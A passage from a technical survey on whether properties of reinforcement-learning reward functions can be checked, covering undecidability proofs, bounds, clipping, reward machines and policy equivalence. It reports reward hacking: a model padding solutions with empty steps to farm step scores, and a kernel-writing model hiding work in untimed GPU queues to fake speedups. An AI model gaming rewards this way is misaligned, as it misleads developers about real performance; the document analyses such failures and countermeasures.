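4. D now answers "yes" for Q and "no" for h, although they compute the same function. This contradicts the assumption that D is correct, so the program supposed in step 2 doesn't exist, and outputs 0 to k settle the answer.

No algorithm can list all always-halting programs, so Q searches through the functions that are 0 from some input onwards, which are easy to list. A similar self-referential argument shows that if any always-halting program agrees with f up to k and gets the answer "no", then one of these functions does too.

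By the theorem, a property is undecidable if there is an always-halting reward for which no finite number of cells settles whether the property holds. For example, the constant reward 0 is bounded, but for any k there is an unbounded reward that returns 0 up to cell k and n at every later cell n. So no algorithm can decide boundedness for all always-halting programs. The same rewards show that "never exceeds 10" and "is 0 everywhere" are undecidable.

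### Hoyrup's theorem for restricted languages

The algorithm D in that theorem has to work for every always-halting program in any language. A checker for primitive recursive programs only has to work for those programs, and the quick test isn't valid for it. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, found exactly which properties such a checker can decide. His theorem applies to any language whose programs all halt and can be listed by an algorithm, including languages for the polynomial-time functions and for the functions that a fixed system of axioms can prove to be always-halting.

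Hoyrup's example of a decidable property that finitely many outputs don't settle uses the position of programs in that list. Number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. For a finite sequence of values v, let K(v) be the number of the first program whose outputs begin with v. An algorithm can compute K(v) by trying program 0, then program 1, and so on, because every run halts. (In a general-purpose language it would get stuck on the first program that hangs.) Now choose an allowance that grows without limit, say 1,000 + n, and consider the property

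K(first n values of f) ≤ 1,000 + n, for every n.

The checker can decide whether program number 1,500 has the property by trying only n = 0 to 499. The program itself produces its first n values, so K for those values is always at most 1,500. The condition can therefore fail only where 1,000 + n is below 1,500.

A tester who has only the outputs can never reach that point. Suppose the first n values are all within the allowance. Only the programs numbered 0 to 1,001 + n are within the allowance for the next value, so at most 1,002 + n different next values are compatible with the property. Any other next value violates it, and the language contains programs that produce the same first n values and then such a value. The answer could therefore still be "no", however many outputs the tester has collected.

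Hoyrup proves that every decidable property comes from conditions of this kind. A tool can confirm a property from the code exactly when some algorithm can list alternatives of the form "the outputs begin with v and stay within the allowance h" that together make up the property. The property is decidable if its negation also has such a list. This is because the only useful fact the code adds to the outputs is an upper limit on the program's number. A tool given the outputs of f and a limit of 1,500, for example, has 1,501 candidate programs to check. It can discard those whose outputs differ from f's, run the confirming algorithm on the others, and stop once it has discarded or confirmed every candidate.

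Reviewers are unlikely to ask about positions in a list of programs, but the example shows that a question about programs in a restricted language can be decidable even when no finite set of outputs determines the answer. Proving undecidability requires a separate reduction for each question, using only programs from that language.

### Finding a zero in a primitive recursive program

Matos proves that no algorithm can decide whether a primitive recursive program ever outputs 0. The step-limited halting test, with `return 0 if halted(c) else 1` as its last line, gives a reduction from the halting problem, provided the test is primitive recursive. Its loop runs n times, and n is fixed before the loop starts. Each call to `step` looks up one instruction in M's finite list, changes one symbol on the tape and moves the head one place, and a snapshot of the tape can be stored as a single whole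 number. None of this needs a `while` loop, so the program is primitive recursive. It outputs 0 for some n exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that could decide whether such programs ever output 0 would solve the halting problem.

Programs can therefore have undecidable properties even when their language's grammar guarantees that they halt. Matos also finds it undecidable whether two such programs compute the same function and whether one has only finitely many output values.

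He then asks which restrictions on the inputs would help, and proves that finding a zero is undecidable exactly when infinitely many inputs are possible. Spacing the inputs further apart doesn't help. Suppose the agent can stop only in cells 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If M halts after 7 steps, the program outputs 0 in cell 10 and every later cell on the list. The output stays at 0 once M has halted, so any infinite set of cells, however sparse, includes one where the program outputs 0.

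### Histories, episode lengths and time-outs

An environment with finitely many states can still give a reward program infinitely many inputs. Take an MDP with one state and one action, "wait", and let the reward program read the whole history:

```
def reward(history):
    return 11 if halted_by(len(history)) == 1 else 0
```

The length of the history now serves the same purpose as the cell number. The environment is simple and the agent has no choices, but the reward exceeds 10 at some step exactly when M halts. A reward machine also responds to the history, but it stores only its current state, which is one of finitely many, so the product MDP is finite and the problem doesn't arise.

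A fixed episode length makes the number of histories finite. In the three-cell corridor, the robot has two actions at each step, so an episode of 20 steps has at most 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 different histories, counting the unfinished ones. A laptop can check a short program on all of them. At 100 steps there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is too many to check. The length has to be a firm maximum. If the episode ends with a probability of 1% after each step, it lasts 100 steps on average, but there is no longest history and the undecidability returns. Discounting isn't a substitute for a maximum length, because it makes late rewards negligible only if their size is limited. Whether it is limited is the first of the five questions.

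The other remedy is a time-out. A wrapper can run the reward program for at most k elementary steps and return 0 if the program hasn't finished. The wrapped program always halts. A program that reads one label per step can read at most k labels, so there are only finitely many cases to check, even if histories can be arbitrarily long. With k = 10 and the three labels of the key-and-door task, the reward depends only on the first ten labels, so checking the 88,573 histories of ten labels or fewer is enough.

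This argument requires the time-out limit to be the same for every input. If the limit grows with the history, the program still always halts, but it can simulate more steps of M as the history gets longer, and the reduction works again. Each elementary step must also handle a fixed amount of data. In Python, `len(history)` is one operation but can return an arbitrarily large number, so limiting the number of Python operations doesn't limit how much the program can find out about its input. A limit in seconds makes the clock an input, because the same history may earn a reward on a fast computer and time out on a busy one.

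A time-out also changes the reward on every input where the original program was too slow. An answer about the wrapped program therefore applies to the reward the agent receives only if the team trains with the wrapper in place.

### Does guaranteed halting make alignment decidable?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the same ideas to whole AI systems. They represent the intended behaviour as a judge function, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary systems. They conclude that designers should build systems that always halt, since this would make alignment and other properties decidable.

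Melo and colleagues' worked case is sound. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always halts. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and one can run the network and the judge on each. For networks that are linear within separate regions of the input space, Melo and colleagues suggest checking the regions instead of the individual inputs.

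The general claim is false because it leaves out the fixed length. Let the system be the step-limited program that outputs 11 once M has halted, and let the judge accept any output up to 10. Both always halt, but the judge accepts every output exactly when M runs forever.

Some of the designs in the paper are better than the claim. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model with a limit on its output length always halts, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. They propose a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. If each step also takes in a fixed number of bits, the total input is finite and the properties are decidable. They also describe a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces a rejected output with a safe one. The filter also works for unlimited inputs, provided the system and the judge halt, because nobody has to verify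 the system in advance. The equivalent for a reward program R is to return min(R(n), 10), which never exceeds 10 whatever R does.

To make a system stop, they also propose subtracting from its reward R(s) a penalty C(t) that grows with time and, after some time T, exceeds R(s) for every state s. This is possible only if R has an upper limit, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary always-halting program with infinitely many possible inputs has one. Even when the condition holds, the penalty only makes stopping the better choice, so a system that chooses badly may continue.

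In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a different reply to Melo and colleagues. He grants that exhaustive search can check any single finite configuration, but denies that an algorithm could certify safety across all finite configurations at once. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof uses a statement describing a finite grid of times and tape positions on which a machine M starts, follows its instructions and halts. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever.

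The mathematics is right, and the step-limited test shows the same thing more simply. For each N, one can decide whether the corridor gives a reward above 10 somewhere in its first N cells, but whether this is false for every N is undecidable. That question covers infinitely many sizes, even though each size is finite.

How much this weakens Melo and colleagues' argument depends on what the guarantee has to cover. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system may turn into a configuration that nobody has checked, so a certificate for today's configuration isn't enough. This is a fair objection to a guarantee about everything the system might become, but it has little force against a team whose reward program reads six fixed-width sensors in episodes of fixed length. That team has one finite configuration to check, and it can check again if it adds a sensor. Gumbau Mezquita also describes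 his opponents as restricting systems to finite domains, which is true of their worked case but not of their general claim. The single program with unlimited inputs refutes the general claim without appealing to self-modification.

### The cost of checking a finite reward

A reward that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer doing a billion checks per second can test them all in about four seconds. With two such numbers, it needs 585 years. Six numbers make 192 bits, which gives 2¹⁹² or about 6 × 10⁵⁷ cases, and a machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 2 × 10³² years. Melo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest keeping systems to something like 2⁸⁰ cases, which the faster machine could check in two weeks.

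These figures apply to a checker that tries every case. A cleverer method may be much faster on a particular program, as with Eureka's sample reward. The worst-case complexity over all programs depends on whether the code has loops.

A program that has no loops or function calls and works on fixed-width numbers runs each line at most once, so a single run is quick. Whether the program can return a given value, such as 1, is therefore an NP question, meaning that every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is an input on which the program returns 1.

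The question is also NP-complete, or as hard as any question in NP. To show this, start from the standard NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and turn the formula into a reward:

```
def reward(x1, x2, x3):
    ok = (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)
    return 1 if ok else 0
```

This program can return 1, for instance when x1 and x3 are true and x2 is false. In general, the reward can be 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, and translating the formula into a program takes little computation. A fast checker for loop-free rewards would therefore give a fast method for solving every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

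Deciding whether a loop-free reward function respects a bound is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, because a reviewer can prove a violation by showing one input whose reward exceeds the bound. Hardness follows from the same program as before, since its reward never exceeds 0 exactly when the formula has no solution. A proof that the bound holds, however, may have to be very long.

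Loops make both questions harder, even if the program's memory is limited to m bits. They become PSPACE-complete, which means as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. ("Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

A checker can stay within modest memory by trying the inputs one at a time and reusing the same space. It also needs to detect runs that will never end, which it can do by counting steps, as with the Turing machine limited to 500 cells of tape. If a program has p lines of code and m bits of memory, any run longer than p × 2ᵐ steps has repeated an earlier state and will loop forever. Counting that far takes only slightly more than m bits.

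The hardness proof starts from a machine M that may use only m cells of tape. Deciding whether M accepts its input within that space is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The proof constructs a reward program that stores M's tape in its own variables, simulates M in a loop and returns 1 if M accepts. A counter stops the loop once M must have repeated a configuration, and the program then returns 0. The program is short, always halts and can return a reward above 0 exactly when M accepts.

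Gumbau Mezquita's other objection to Melo and colleagues is that checking even one fixed finite structure can be PSPACE-hard. He is right about the worst case, and he adds that many specifications are easier. But he also infers, assuming P ≠ PSPACE, that some specifications have no checker faster than exponential time, which doesn't follow. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so the assumption rules out polynomial-time checkers but not ones with running times between polynomial and exponential.

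The reward program in the hardness proof ignores its input, so the difficulty comes entirely from the length of a single run. With 100 bits of memory, that run could last more than 10³⁰ steps. Nobody could train an agent on a reward that took so long to compute. If a time-out stops every run after, say, a million steps, anyone can quickly verify that the program can return 1, given an input that makes it do so and a record of the run.

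## Checking whether a reward is bounded and whether its maximum can be reached

A reviewer who asks whether a reward is bounded may mean any of several things. For a reward program R, the possible questions are:

1. Is every reward between −B and B, for a particular number B?
2. Is there any B for which this is true?
3. Does some input earn a particular reward m?
4. Does some input earn the highest reward? More exactly, does R attain its supremum, the smallest number that no reward exceeds?
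5. Can the agent get to such an input from its starting state?

A bound matters mostly because it limits the influence of rare events. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, an event with a probability of one in a million can change the expected reward of a step by at most 0.00002.

A bounded reward can have no maximum. Suppose that stopping in cell n of the endless corridor gives a reward of R(n) = 1 − 2^(−n), so the rewards are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The supremum is 1, but no cell has that reward. Without discounting there is no optimal policy, because stopping one cell later always gives a slightly higher reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent should stop in cell 3. The returns from stopping in cells 1 to 4 are about 0.45, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.62, and they keep falling after that.

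Discounting has this effect on every bounded reward in the corridor, because γⁿR(n) shrinks towards 0 as n grows. If some cell gives a positive reward, only finitely many cells can match or exceed its return, and one of them is the best. If no cell does, the agent gets the maximum return of 0 by walking forever. With an unbounded reward, the return can still grow without limit. For example, when R(n) = 2ⁿ and γ = 0.9, the return from cell n is 1.8ⁿ.

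### Tables and reward machines

For a tabular reward, one pass through the entries answers the first four questions. It finds the largest absolute value, which is the smallest B that works, and shows whether m appears. Because the table is finite, it always has a highest entry, so the reward can reach its maximum.

Answering the fifth question requires searching the environment. The search marks the starting state, then every state that some action can lead to with positive probability, and repeats from the newly marked states until it finds no new ones. The agent can receive m exactly when a marked state has a possible move with reward m. The search ignores the size of the probabilities, so a "yes" means only that some policy has some chance of receiving m. Finding the highest such chance takes a separate calculation, which is also routine for a finite MDP.

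Scanning the table without also searching for reachable states can give a misleading maximum. The six-state table for the key-and-door task has 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 entries, of which 12 describe possible moves. Suppose a typo puts a 5 in the entry for pushing against the wall at the door while holding the key. The scan gives a maximum of 5, but the robot can never earn that reward because it leaves the key in the lock whenever it enters that cell.

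Reward machines also have a finite list of outputs. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) use symbols that record which of k events have just happened. There are 2ᵏ such symbols, so a machine with |U| states has |U| × 2ᵏ outputs to scan.

That number can be much larger than the diagram suggests. In an office task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot has to deliver coffee without stepping on decorations. The machine has two working states and eight possible events, so its full list has 512 outputs. It gives a reward of 1 when the robot already has the coffee, "office" is among the events and "decoration" isn't. 64 of the outputs meet those conditions, but if no location has two marks, only one of the 64 can occur.

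To find out which outputs can occur, one searches the product MDP. For the key-and-door task, with u₀ for "no key" and u₁ for "has key", the search starts at ⟨middle, u₀⟩ and finds these states:

| Product state | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨middle, u₀⟩ | to ⟨left, u₁⟩, pay 0 | to ⟨door, u₀⟩, pay 0 |
| ⟨left, u₁⟩ | stay, pay 0 | to ⟨middle, u₁⟩, pay 0 |
| ⟨door, u₀⟩ | to ⟨middle, u₀⟩, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
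| ⟨middle, u₁⟩ | to ⟨left, u₁⟩, pay 0 | to ⟨door, u₀⟩, pay 1 |

The robot can reach four of the six product states. It can't be in the left cell without a key or at the door with one. The highest reward is 1, which the robot earns by moving left, right, right.

The search matters even when the machine is correct. Xu and colleagues point out that several machines can encode the same reward for a given environment. These machines agree on every sequence of labels that the environment can produce but may differ on other sequences, so two correct machines can have different largest outputs.

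Individual rewards are bounded even in the pushdown reward machines of Varricchione and colleagues, which add a stack of unlimited height. The stack can make the product MDP infinite, but each reward depends only on the machine state, the incoming symbol and the top of the stack, which have finitely many combinations.

### Totals over a whole run

A bound on each reward doesn't always bound the sum of the rewards. In the key-and-door task, the robot can go left, right, right and left again, which earns 1 and brings it back to where it started. If it repeats this loop, it has earned k after 4k steps, so without discounting the total has no limit.

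A finite table or machine allows arbitrarily large undiscounted totals exactly when the agent can reach a positive cycle, a loop of moves whose rewards add up to more than 0. The agent can repeat such a cycle to raise its total without limit. If no positive cycle is reachable, cutting the loops out of a route never lowers its total, and only finitely many routes have no loops, so the totals are bounded.

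The Bellman–Ford algorithm, with its signs reversed, finds positive cycles quickly. For each state it stores the highest total of any route found so far, and in each round it tries to raise these totals by adding one move to the routes. If there is no positive cycle, the best route to a state never has to repeat a state, so with N reachable states the totals stop changing after N − 1 rounds. A change in round N therefore means there is a positive cycle. The key-and-door product has four reachable states. Round 3 raises the total for ⟨door, u₀⟩ from 0 to 1, and round 4 raises the total for ⟨middle, u₀⟩ from 0 to 1. The change in round 4 reveals the cycle.

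Ending the episode removes the cycle. In the product that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, every reward is 0 after the machine enters a terminal state. If opening the door led to a terminal state, the robot could earn at most 1 in total.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found a positive cycle in practice. They trained a small language model to solve maths problems, and part of its reward came from a second model that scored each solution step between 0 and 1. The language model learned to add short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In the example they print, meaningless steps earned only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the model could add any number of them, and that solution had a return of 146.42. Training this way produced lower accuracy than a plain reward for correct answers.

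Gao and colleagues propose two repairs, both of which bound the total. "Clip" subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so no step can raise the total. "Delta" sets each reward to the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Nearly all the terms cancel in the sum, which can't exceed 1 however many steps there are. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both among current methods against repetition. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the minimum of the step rewards, which an extra step can't increase.

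In an environment with chance events, a positive cycle means only that arbitrarily large totals are possible. Suppose an agent repeatedly tosses a fair coin, gaining 1 point for heads and losing 2 for tails. Heads is a positive cycle, and the total has no upper bound because a run of n heads earns n points. But the probability of even ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the agent loses half a point per toss on average.

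An end component is a set of states and actions that an agent can stay inside forever while still being able to get from any state in the set to any other. Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018) showed in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* that some policy inside an end component makes the total reward grow to infinity with probability 1 exactly when the best long-run average reward per step is positive. Linear programming can compute this average in polynomial time. For the key-and-door product, it is 1/4.

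Even when the average reward is exactly 0, the total can be unbounded. Suppose an agent repeatedly tosses a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and −1 for tails. With probability 1, the total eventually passes every threshold, both upwards and downwards. If the agent can also quit, it can toss until it is k points ahead and then stop, for any k, so the best expected total has no upper bound. Baier and colleagues note that this policy needs unlimited memory, because the agent has to know how far behind it is. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides, for any finite MDP with rational rewards, whether some policy makes the total pass every threshold.

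With discounting, none of this analysis is necessary. If no reward is larger than Rmax in absolute value, the return is at most

Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + … = Rmax/(1 − γ),

a bound that *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a lemma for every policy. It can be loose. For the key-and-door task at γ = 0.9 it gives 10, while the best possible return is about 2.36.

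The converse is false, since rewards can grow without limit while the return stays finite. If the agent earns 1 on the first step, 2 on the second, 3 on the third and so on, the return is 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9. At the same γ, rewards that double at each step give an infinite return.

### Reward programs

For reward programs with infinitely many inputs, all five questions are undecidable, even if every program halts. The proofs for the first four reuse the step-limited halting test, with a different last line for each question:

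| Question | Last line | "Yes" exactly when | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every reward between −B and B? | `return B + 1 if halted(c) else 0` | M never halts | Π1-complete |
| Is there any bound? | `return n if halted(c) else 0` | M never halts | Σ2-complete |
| Does some input earn m? | `return m if halted(c) else m - 1` | M halts | Σ1-complete |
| Is the supremum attained? | `return 1 if halted(c) else 1 - 2**(-n)` | M halts | Σ2-complete |

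These one-line changes are enough to prove undecidability. They also give the exact level for a particular B and a particular m. The two Σ2 entries need a longer program, given below.

A search can find an input whose reward exceeds a particular bound B, such as 10, but it can't confirm that no such input exists. When B = 0, the question is whether the reward is 0 everywhere, which Matos proves is Π1-complete for primitive recursive programs.

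Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, finds the same asymmetry for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and enforces rules of the form "never do X". One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and misbehaves only if it finds one. The corresponding reward would be B + 1 in cell n if there is such a number up to n, and 0 otherwise. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists. Certifying that this reward never exceeds B would therefore prove the conjecture.

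Pérez-Acle also shows how little room a checking tool has. Take any tool that approves programs and never approves one that breaks the rule. In terms of rewards, the program it fails on looks like this:

```
def reward(n):
    # run the tool on this program's own text for n steps
    return B + 1 if tool_approves_within(n) else 0
```

If the tool ever approved this program, the program would return a reward of B + 1 from some cell onwards, and the tool would have approved a program that breaks the bound. A reliable tool therefore never approves it, so the program's reward is 0 everywhere and stays within the bound. The program consists of the tool plus a fixed number of extra lines, so a reliable tool of n bits fails to approve a harmless program of about n bits, however large n is.

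Programs like these may be rare in practice. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

Checking whether a reward has any bound at all is harder than checking a particular bound, even though the reviewer no longer has to name a number. The last line in the table shows that no algorithm can confirm boundedness for every bounded reward. With `return 0 if halted(c) else n`, the reward is unbounded exactly when M runs forever, so no algorithm can confirm unboundedness for every unbounded reward either.

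Matos located the exact level with a short counting program. It takes a primitive recursive function f and counts the inputs from 0 to n at which f is 0:

```
def g(n):
    m = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        if f(i) == 0:
            m = m + 1
    return m
```

If f is 0 only at inputs 2, 5 and 11, then g increases to 3 and stays there. If f has infinitely many zeros, g grows without bound. So g takes finitely many values exactly when f has finitely many zeros.

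Deciding whether f has finitely many zeros is Σ2-complete. To prove this, Matos takes an arbitrary program e and numbers all pairs (x, t) of an input and a number of steps. The function f is 0 at (x, t) if e halts on x after exactly t steps, and 1 otherwise. Each input on which e halts gives f one zero, so f has finitely many zeros exactly when e halts on only finitely many inputs, and deciding whether a program does so is the standard Σ2-complete problem. Combining the two steps makes g a reward that counts the halting runs of e, so g is bounded exactly when e has finitely many halting runs.

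Matos's theorem is about functions with whole-number values, which are bounded exactly when they take finitely many values. A reward with rational values can be bounded and still take infinitely many values, as 1 − 2^(−n) does. Checking boundedness is still Σ2-complete for rational rewards. It is in Σ2 because "there is a B such that every reward is between −B and B" has the Σ2 pattern, and it is Σ2-hard because whole-number rewards are a special case.

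Even if g's highest reward has stayed at 3 for a billion cells, a tester can't tell whether a fourth zero will appear. Naming a specific bound B, even a generous one, is therefore better, because a single input can refute the claim that the reward never exceeds B, whereas no finite set of inputs can refute the claim that *some* bound exists.

The program with `return m if halted(c) else m - 1` never returns more than m, but knowing this limit in advance doesn't help a reviewer determine whether the program can reach it. A tester can confirm that some input makes the program return m by finding one, but can't in general confirm that no input does.

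Replacing the last line of Matos's program with `return 1 - 2**(-m)` shows that deciding whether a reward function attains its supremum is also Σ2-complete. If f has finitely many zeros, the count m stops growing and the reward reaches a highest value. Otherwise, the reward keeps approaching 1 without reaching it. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the problem is Σ2-complete even when the reward is guaranteed to be bounded.

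Both Σ2 results depend on exact arithmetic. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number can't be larger than about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and there are only finitely many such numbers. If a program always returns one of them (and never the special values for infinity or "not a number"), its rewards are bounded and some input earns the highest reward. The program for 1 − 2^(−n) reaches 1, because the computer rounds the result up from n = 54 onwards. The questions about a particular B or a particular m stay undecidable with floating-point arithmetic, because the same reductions work.

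**Reaching the maximum.** In the endless corridor the agent can walk to any cell, so it can always reach an input that earns m. In other environments, reaching such an input can be the only difficulty. Let the states be snapshots of the machine M, with a single action, "wait", that advances M by one step, and let the reward be 1 if M has halted and 0 otherwise. The highest reward is clearly 1, and some snapshots earn it, but the agent can reach one from the starting snapshot exactly when M halts. So if a program computes the environment and the number of states is unlimited, the fifth question, whether the agent can reach the maximum, is undecidable even for a one-line reward.

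### Clipping the reward

A designer who needs a bound doesn't have to find out whether the reward already has one. A wrapper can impose it:

```
def clipped(n):
    return max(-B, min(B, R(n)))
```

If the last line of a reward program clips the output of R to the range from −B to B, the reward is bounded whatever R returns. R must still return something, so a program that might hang also needs a time-out. A parser can check that a program ends in this line, so it is practical to require it in every program in a large batch.

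If the rewards of R already lie between −B and B, clipping leaves them and the optimal policies unchanged. Otherwise, all rewards above B become equal, and so do all rewards below −B. No algorithm can always tell in advance which case applies, because the clipped and original programs agree everywhere exactly when R respects the bound. However, the wrapper can log each change it makes to a reward.

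Clipping became common with early work on video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), one algorithm learned seven games whose scores differed greatly in scale. To use the same learning rate for all of them, its designers changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. They warned that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

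*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns at least 100 points and eating a pellet earns 25. Suppose the agent has time for either one ghost or three pellets. The ghost is worth more in the game, 100 points against 75, but clipping reduces each reward to 1, which makes the three pellets worth more. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when all nonzero rewards are larger than 1, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it earns a reward rather than how much it earns. Clipping isn't always bad for learning, since performance in some games got worse when the 2016 experiments removed it.

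The damage depends on where the limit is. Recent systems that train language models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, reward them for speed and cap the reward. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a correct kernel that runs s times as fast as the reference earns a bonus of

min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5).

A kernel that is twice as fast earns 0.375, and the bonus reaches its cap at a speedup of 4. Speedups during training are typically well below that, so the cap hardly affects ordinary rewards and mainly guards against faulty measurements. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) also takes a logarithm but sets the limit at a speedup of 16, so its reward still distinguishes an eightfold speedup from a fourfold one.

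A designer can also assign a fixed reward to each milestone, so the reward can take only finitely many values. In an experiment from *CUDA Agent* (2026), a milestone reward produced correct kernels about as often as rewarding the raw speedup ratio did, but the kernels were much faster.

Clipping guarantees a bound, but it doesn't show whether some unexpected input earns a high reward. Suppose intended behaviour earns at most 1, and a bug gives a reward of one million on an input nobody anticipated. Clipping rewards at B = 1.5 reduces this to 1.5, which is still the highest reward available.

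Applying some other fixed function h to the outputs doesn't make the question decidable either, except in trivial cases. Matos proves this for the question of whether the wrapped program ever outputs 0, and the same argument works for any reward m. Suppose that h(a) = m for some value a and h(b) ≠ m for some value b. Then the program ending in `return a if halted(c) else b` can output m after wrapping exactly when M halts. The question is decidable only if h never outputs m or always outputs m. If h never outputs m, the wrapped program can't return that reward, but we still can't decide in general whether the original program could.

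In *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward was the running time of a reference kernel divided by that of the new one, a ratio with no upper limit in its formula. The timer measured only the work in the graphics processor's main queue. The model learned to open additional queues, whose work the timer missed, and 82 of the 250 kernels it wrote did this, producing an apparent 18-fold speedup.

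As one countermeasure, they subtract the average reward, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to between −1.5 and 1.5, so that no single solution dominates training, "whether legitimate or not". The clip treats false and real speedups the same way. They chose 1.5 because a speedup of 1.5 times is already significant, but that is an odd reason, since after the division 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations.

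To deal with the exploits themselves, Li and colleagues changed the timer so that it waits for every queue. When a reward jumps, a second model reads the code and compares it with the three most similar cases in a database of known exploits. If a measurement shows a speedup above 3, they also repeat it on another processor of the same type and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%. Repeating the measurement catches random errors but wouldn't expose the additional queues, because the original timer doesn't wait for them on any processor.

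## Checking whether two rewards favour the same policies

Clipping a reward sometimes changes which policy is best and sometimes doesn't. The same doubt arises whenever somebody edits a reward function that a reviewer has already approved, and whether the approval still holds depends on what the two versions have in common. In a given environment, two rewards R₁ and R₂ can agree in three ways, from strongest to weakest:

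1. They give the same number for every transition that can occur.
2. They rank all policies in the same order, including ties.
3. They have the same set of optimal policies. Such rewards are policy-equivalent.

Doubling every reward changes the policies' values but not their ranking. Other edits can change the ranking without changing which policies are optimal. Suppose an agent has three actions in its starting state. Action a gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action b gives no immediate reward, but one step later the agent receives 1.2 and the episode ends. Action c gives no reward and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, b is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so it ranks above a. If the reward for a were −5 instead of 1, b would still be the best action, but a would drop from second place to last.

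The best action can change even if an edit keeps all the rewards in the same order. Suppose the reward for a rises from 1 to 2, and the reward for b from 1.2 to 2.1. The reward for b is still larger, but a is now the better action, by 2 to 1.89. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this kind of edit a zero-preserving monotonic transformation in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Doubling both rewards would have given 2 and 2.4, and b would still be better, by 2.16 to 2.

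### Proxies and true rewards

If training always found an optimal policy, comparing optimal policies would be enough. It often doesn't, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking of policies may be prudent. An earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), gives a stronger reason to care about the ranking. It compares a proxy, which is the reward the agent trains on, with a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if some policy π earns more than another policy π′ under the proxy but less under the true reward. Moving from π′ to π then looks like progress during training but makes the behaviour worse.

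Their main theorem is that two rewards can avoid this only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same under it. The theorem requires a finite number of states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The rewards may depend only on the current transition. A policy is stationary if its choice of action, which may be random, depends only on the current state. The policies being compared must include at least one stationary policy and all stationary policies with close enough action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies meets this condition.

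The proof is easier if the agent may also pick a whole policy at random at the start and stick to it:

1. Suppose that the pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards. (Take a best policy for each reward. If neither were best under both, these two policies would make the pair hackable.) In the same way, some policy is worst under both.
2. Let π_λ be the policy that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Its expected return rises steadily with λ under both rewards.
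3. Any policy π therefore earns the same as π_α under R₁ for exactly one number α, and the same as π_β under R₂ for exactly one number β.
4. If α is less than β, pick a number δ between them. Then π_δ beats π under R₁ and loses to it under R₂, which makes the pair hackable. The same argument works if α is greater than β.
5. So α = β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this number.

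A stationary policy can't toss a coin once and remember the result, so the full theorem needs a different proof. This proof uses the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight for each state–action pair is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If a policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this pair is unhackable, because a list that scores higher under the proxy adds at least one counted room and at worst drops the kitchen, so its true reward can't be lower. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, which has a higher true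 reward.

If the robot can choose randomly, even the first proxy is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, earns 0.6 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward.

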